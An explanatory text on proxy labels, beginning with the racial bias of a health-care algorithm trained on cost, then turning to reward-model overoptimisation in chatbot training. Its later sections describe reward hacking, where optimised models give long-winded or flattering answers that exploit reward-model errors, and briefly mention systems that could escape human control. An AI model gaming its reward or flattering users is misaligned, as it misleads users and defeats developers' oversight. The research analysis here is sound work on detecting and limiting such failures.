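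In the study's best-known result, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but an algorithm that predicted need would not select 46.5% Black patients. The simulation used conditions recorded in the year being predicted, which would not be available in advance, and it never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its highest-ranked patients were Black.

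### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same average costs. At the median score, the average was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm therefore predicted cost without a large racial bias.

The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer specialist visits and planned procedures, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and that discrimination and lower trust in the health system also reduce the care Black patients receive. Overall, Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than White patients but had 58% more chronic conditions.

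In the four-term split, the harm came from the proxy gap, which more cost data would not close. Even a perfect cost model would rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient whose care cost more. Uniform shrinkage cancelled part of the gap in some of the regression examples, but it cannot help here because the health system uses only the ranking of the scores. Multiplying all predictions by the same positive number leaves that ranking unchanged.

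Optum, the UnitedHealth business behind the algorithm, disputed the interpretation. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, it said the study had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, and that cost was only one of many data elements meant for selecting patients. Accurate cost predictions do not resolve the criticism, because they reproduce the difference between cost and need. The other data would matter if doctors used it to correct the scores.

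Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with two other ways of selecting patients. The enrolled patients were 19.2% Black and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3% and 3.4%, and chance could easily explain the difference in the percentage of Black patients. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have given 26.9% and 6.4%. Doctors' judgement therefore did little to correct the scores at this health system, although administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

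### The same features with three labels

In the experiment closest to the regression theory, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients and features, changing only the label: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. They trained on two thirds of the patients and tested on the rest. The next table describes the 3% of test patients whom each model ranked highest.

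| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. In the regression examples, training on a wrong target could work better than training on the right one when data were scarce or the right target's labels were noisy. That did not happen here, with tens of thousands of training records.

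Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar and stress the racial composition of the selected groups, which varies almost twofold. But the model trained on chronic conditions selected patients with 41% more of those conditions than the model trained on total costs did. Even a hospital that cared only about total illness, not its distribution between groups, would have had a good reason to change the label.

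### What the developer did

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the features and the training method but replaced cost as the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The two groups planned to develop a better measure of health for a future version.

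New York State regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth. According to Government Technology, they asked the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, take the developer's result as evidence that choosing a better target can sometimes fix the problem. This case was easy in one respect, because the records already contained a usable alternative to cost.

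### Group differences in the average error

The regression theory measures error as an average over all examples, which can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 18% of the patients with a certain score are Black and have, on average, one more chronic condition than the White patients, about the difference at the 97th percentile. Ignoring this difference adds 0.18 × 0.82 × 1² ≈ 0.15 to the mean squared error in the number of conditions. If that number has a standard deviation of 2 within each group, the total error is 4.15, so removing the difference would lower the error by less than 4%.

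Random errors unrelated to race could add the same 0.15 without pushing either group down the ranking. To detect a difference between the groups, a developer therefore has to compare their outcomes at equal scores, as the study did.

### Leaving out features when only cost labels exist

If a developer has no measure of need to train on, removing some features from the cost model can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that removing a feature lowers the true error if, among people who are alike in all other features, its correlations with the proxy and the true target have opposite signs.

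For linear models with plenty of data, the exact condition is less strict. Let v be the variance of the part of a feature that the other features do not predict. If one unit of that part raises the proxy by p and the true target by t, then including the feature adds v(p − t)² to the true error, and leaving it out adds vt². Leaving it out is therefore better whenever t/p is less than 1/2, which is the threshold from the section on ridge regression applied to a single feature. Deleting features in the work of Ildiz and colleagues reduced errors caused by limited data, but this condition holds even with unlimited data.

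Past costs are a plausible feature to remove, because among patients with the same current illnesses they may predict future spending much better than future illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested removing them, along with age, sex and race, using a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict costs from all 150 features and another from the 128 that remained after the removal. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Because they removed all these features together, the test does not show how much of the improvement came from removing past costs.

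### Detecting the gap without true labels

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Held-out cost data cannot reveal this bias, because a model can predict cost equally well for both groups. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when a second proxy can reveal it.

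A score satisfies sufficiency if people with the same score have the same expected outcome in every group. Suppose that need influences both cost and the number of diagnosed conditions, so that either can serve as a proxy for need. Here, a proxy is called unbiased if it does not depend on group among people with equal need. A score that satisfies sufficiency for need also satisfies it for every unbiased proxy. So if an unbiased proxy differs between groups at the same score, need must differ too.

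Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. A biased proxy is worse, because a score that satisfies sufficiency for cost violates it for need unless several effects cancel. If the proxy is instead a cause of the true target, the guarantees for an unbiased proxy are reversed. Equal proxy outcomes then imply equal true outcomes, but a difference in the proxy does not prove a difference in the target.

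Mhasawade and colleagues also used the synthetic hospital data to train models that predict cost, treating the number of chronic conditions as the unbiased proxy. When the model did not use race, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race made costs at equal scores roughly the same, which a developer looking only at costs could have mistaken for a fix, but it widened the difference in chronic conditions. The model could now learn that Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, and it lowered their scores accordingly.

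This test works only if the developer knows that at least one proxy is unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open whether anyone can detect the bias without one.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, compare candidate labels using a small sample. For each label, they estimate how many examples a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data, separately for patients with high and low values of the label. They recommend the label for which these estimates differ least between groups. With 1,024 patients from the hospital data, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when total cost defined high risk, but the difference was not statistically significant when chronic conditions defined it.

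The method picked the label that the earlier study had favoured, but the method does not measure need. Two groups of high-risk patients can look alike even when the label is wrong, and they can differ under a correct label because they have different illnesses. The method is therefore better suited to flagging labels for closer study than to choosing one.

### The measure of need is also a proxy

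Patients need access to a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the number of recorded conditions may itself be biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical data miss illnesses because of substandard care and barriers to access. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) adds that diagnosis codes are used mainly for billing and can misclassify disease.

If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true difference in illness at equal scores is even larger than the study found, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still rank Black patients too low. Coots and colleagues give a similar example for diabetes, where a label based only on past diagnoses can understate the risk in groups with less access to care. Their own label also uses blood tests from a national health survey.

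The programme can also change the relation between cost and need. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the synthetic data and found that the cost proxy's error rates differed substantially between enrolled and other patients. One possible reason is that these programmes increase spending on primary care while trying to prevent hospital stays. The difference probably does not affect the study's main results, according to the reanalysis, but it complicates training on costs from patients already in the programme.

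Even a perfect measure of illness would not show who benefits most from extra care. Health systems assume that the sickest patients do, but some of them may have conditions that closer attention from nurses cannot improve. Coots and colleagues argue that developers should judge an algorithm by its consequences for patients, not by whether it selects equal shares of each group. For a care programme, that requires estimating how much enrolment changes each patient's health, for example by assigning some places at random.

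## Maximising a reward model fitted by regression

The algorithm for the care programmes could only rank existing patients. To train a chatbot, developers have people compare pairs of answers and fit a reward model to predict their judgements. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is a more demanding use of a fitted model, because the chatbot can produce answers unlike any that the judges saw.

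Excess risk is a poor guide to the reward model's error on answers chosen to maximise its score, because it gives little weight to errors on features that barely varied in the training data. Optimisation can push such a feature far outside its usual range, where the error has a large effect on the predicted reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes typical results, in which answers become long-winded or flatter the user because these traits were associated with high ratings in training.

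### One fit, two ways of maximising it

Real reward models usually learn from comparisons, but a linear reward fitted by least squares shows the problem with simpler arithmetic. Suppose each output has two independent Gaussian features with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.01, so Σ = diag(1, 0.01). The true reward has coefficients β* = (1, 0), and the fitted reward has β̂ = (1, 3). The excess risk is

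1 × 0² + 0.01 × 3² = 0.09,

which is 9% of the true reward's variance.

In best-of-K sampling, the developer draws K outputs from the training distribution and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. The fitted reward x₁ + 3x₂ has variance 1.09, and its covariance with the true reward x₁ is 1, so outputs with a fitted reward of r have an average true reward of r/1.09. If m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, the highest fitted reward averages √1.09 · m_K, and the true reward of that output averages m_K/√1.09, or 0.96 m_K. Selecting on the true reward would give m_K, so the developer gets 96% of the attainable gain for any K.

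If the developer can now choose any output whose feature vector has length at most 1 (the unit ball), the fitted reward is highest at (1, 3)/√10, where the true reward is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The best possible choice, (1, 0), has a true reward of 1, so maximising the same fit now achieves only 32% of the attainable gain.

Both percentages are cosines of the angle between β̂ and β*. For best-of-K sampling, the angle is weighted by Σ, as is the excess risk. For the unit ball, both features have equal weight, so the squared error in the second coefficient counts 100 times as much as it does under Σ.

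Regression tends to produce this kind of error. With n labels and noise variance σ², the standard error of a least-squares coefficient is about σ/√(n × variance of the feature), which is ten times larger for the second feature than for the first. The judges may also reward the second feature, in which case the error is a proxy gap that collecting more of their labels would not remove.

A ridge penalty helps in this example. With unlimited labels from judges whose coefficients are (1, 3), a penalty of 0.1 gives a fit of (0.91, 0.27). Maximising that fit over the unit ball achieves 96% of the highest possible true reward. But the penalty also raises the excess risk on the judges' own labels from zero to 0.08, so a developer who tuned it on those labels would choose no penalty. The penalty would also do harm if the true reward depended strongly on the second feature.

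### When more selection lowers the true reward

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. The example shows a mild form of this effect, in which the developer gains less than the fitted reward predicts. It cannot show a more worrying form, in which the true reward rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger, even though the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across all outputs. With Gaussian features, the average true reward is a linear function of the fitted reward, so if the correlation is positive, stronger selection always increases the average true reward. A larger ball does not produce a fall either, because the true reward grows in proportion to the radius.

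The true reward can fall if the proxy's error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a proxy that equals the true reward plus an independent error. In one of their cases, the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. The next table gives values for an error that exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5, for x above 0.01. Across all outputs, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.999.

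| Outputs kept, ranked by proxy | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| all | 0.50 |
| top 10% | 0.95 |
| top 1% | 0.99 |
| top 0.1% | 0.95 |
| top 0.01% | 0.84 |
| top 0.001% | 0.69 |
| top 0.0001% | 0.58 |

Selecting down to about the top 1% mainly finds good outputs. Under stricter selection, an output needs a proxy score above 1, which requires a positive error however good the output is. As the threshold rises, the required error becomes so large that the output's quality hardly affects its chance of passing, and the average true reward drifts back towards 0.50. Among the selected outputs, the proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error has a lighter, exponential tail, the average levels off instead of falling.

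If the error is independent of the true reward, it can undo the benefit of selection but cannot make the average true reward worse than before selection, because a better output always has at least as good a chance of being selected. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In the case they call benign, the true reward and the error are jointly Gaussian, the true reward varies more than the error, and the average true reward keeps rising as selection gets stronger. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly in outputs with a low true reward, and selection drives the average true reward down to its minimum.

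Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that the true reward falls faster in this example when the error's tail is lighter. This is true at a given proxy score, but not at a given strength of selection. In their model, the average true reward of outputs whose error exceeds x equals the share of such outputs. If a developer keeps the top 0.1% of outputs, their average true reward is therefore about 0.001, however heavy or light the tail is.

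Excess risk cannot warn a developer about heavy tails, because it depends only on variances and covariances. Suppose that the second feature in the earlier example is zero in almost all outputs but is +10 or −10, with equal probability, in one output out of 10,000. Its variance is still 0.01, so the excess risk is still 0.09 and the correlation between the two rewards is still 0.96. Best-of-K sampling now gives a true reward of about 3.1 with 1,000 samples but only 1.1 with 100,000, because the larger sample nearly always contains an output with an undeserved bonus of 30. (With even more samples the true reward recovers, since the developer can choose among many such outputs.)

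### Penalising distance from a base model

Developers often train the chatbot itself to score highly instead of sampling many answers. The model in training is called a policy. To stop it from drifting too far, they maximise

E[r̂] − λ · KL(π‖π₀).

Here r̂ is the fitted reward, π is the policy, and π₀ is the base model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the policy's distribution of outputs differs from the base model's. The penalty λ now applies to this divergence instead of the length of a coefficient vector. Under the best policy, the probability of each output is proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(r̂/λ).

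In the Gaussian example, if the base model is the training distribution, this policy shifts the average output by Σβ̂/λ. The factor Σ limits movement along features that hardly varied in training, so the policy achieves 96% of the true reward attainable at the same divergence. The penalty therefore gives the same protection as sampling, provided the judges saw answers similar to the base model's.

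Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the loss for any reward and base model. Let r* be the true reward and e = r̂ − r* the proxy's error. Compared with optimising r* at the same λ, optimising the proxy loses

Cov(r*, w · [1 − exp(e/λ)/E*[exp(e/λ)]]), where w = exp(r*/λ)/E[exp(r*/λ)].

The covariance and E are taken over the base model's outputs, and E* is taken over the outputs of the best policy for r*. The penalty affects the error through the factor exp(e/λ), and halving λ squares this factor.

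If the error is independent of the true reward and the averages are finite, the formula gives a loss of zero. The policy moves further from the base model than it needs to, but its true reward is the same. A loss arises when the proxy overrates bad outputs. Suppose a base model produces good answers, worth 1, and bad answers, worth 0, in equal numbers, and the proxy scores them correctly. One answer in 1,000 is of a third kind, long and flattering but empty, which is worth 0 but which the proxy scores 2. The mean squared error is only 0.004, and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.99.

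| Penalty λ | True reward, optimising the proxy | True reward, optimising r* |
|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The formula's loss, which is the difference between the last two columns, is small down to λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.1, 98% of the policy's answers are of the empty kind.

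Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. Strictly, this describes their upper bound, because the loss itself cannot exceed the range of the true reward. The bound is

C · √Var(r*) · √E[e²], with C at most exp(2B/λ)/λ,

where B is the largest absolute value that either reward can take. If the judges' answers came from the base model, E[e²] is the excess risk. A small regression error therefore guarantees a small loss only when the penalty is strong. With B = 1, the limit on C is 7.4 at λ = 1 and about five billion at λ = 0.1.

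### Experiments with language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy by best-of-K sampling and, separately, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights step by step to increase the reward.

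With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-K sampling,

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. The peaks are at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker.

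The term a·d is proportional to d, like the gain in the Gaussian example. The other term describes the decline in gold reward, which that example lacks. Gao and colleagues prove that independent Gaussian noise cannot cause this decline, and they attribute it mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the training data, but not beyond a certain length.

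A decline also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

How far optimisation can usefully go depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in a simple model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

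√min(log M, KL),

where M is the number of comparisons. The divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward that best-of-K sampling reached was almost exactly a straight-line function of √log M, although log M fitted nearly as well. For larger proxies, √log M was clearly better. The theory explains why the gains stop but not why they reverse. In its construction, the proxy equals the average true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder cannot lower the true reward on average.

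Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether a more accurate reward model is a better training target. Their reward models were language models that judged pairs of short stories, either directly or after reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained on the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge than the policy trained on the reasoning judge. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy when it was partly trained and 79.2% accurate than later in its training, when it was 82.3% accurate.

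The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less conclusive than it looks. The gold judge also answered directly, so it may favour the same kinds of story as the direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the resulting stories, it chose those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy at its peak began with the same line, which suggests that a high gold rating does not guarantee good writing.

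### Can developers limit the loss?

Developers can try to avoid the region where the true reward falls by penalising divergence, combining several reward models or collecting new judgements. The evidence partly supports each remedy.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever penalty they used. In their experiment, the penalty therefore worked like stopping early: it could prevent the decline but did not raise the peak. It can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths, and the weakest gave the best result. The policy's gold rating peaked at about 1,120 points, compared with less than 380 under the strongest. (These are Elo points, a scale computed from pairwise comparisons, as in chess.)

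The right strength is hard to know without checking the true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to reduce the true reward. Developers can look for that decline by collecting human judgements during training, as the experiments did with gold models. This works only if the judges recognise bad outputs and the developers can undo the damage, so the paper's argument is strongest for systems that could escape human control.

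Averaging several reward models reduces errors that are independent between them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward of the resulting policy approaches the value it would have with infinitely many models, and that the difference shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. Errors that all the models share remain. In the two-feature example, averaging would reduce noise in the second coefficient, but if the judges themselves reward that feature, every model learns the same wrong value of 3. Penalising outputs whose reward is uncertain, an approach that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, has the same limitation, because with enough labels from such judges the reward model's uncertainty about the coefficient is small even though the coefficient is wrong.

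Collecting new judgements of the policy's own outputs addresses the problem more directly, because features that hardly varied before may vary a lot in these outputs. If the variance of the second feature rises from 0.01 to 1, one new label provides as much information about its coefficient as 100 old ones. The new labels must reflect the true reward, however, because judges who rewarded the wrong feature before will keep doing so. A developer can combine a few true labels with many older proxy labels by weighting them, as in ordinary regression.

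Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of new labels. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each step, the final gold reward is higher by b·d·log k than with a single reward model. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and reward models adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.
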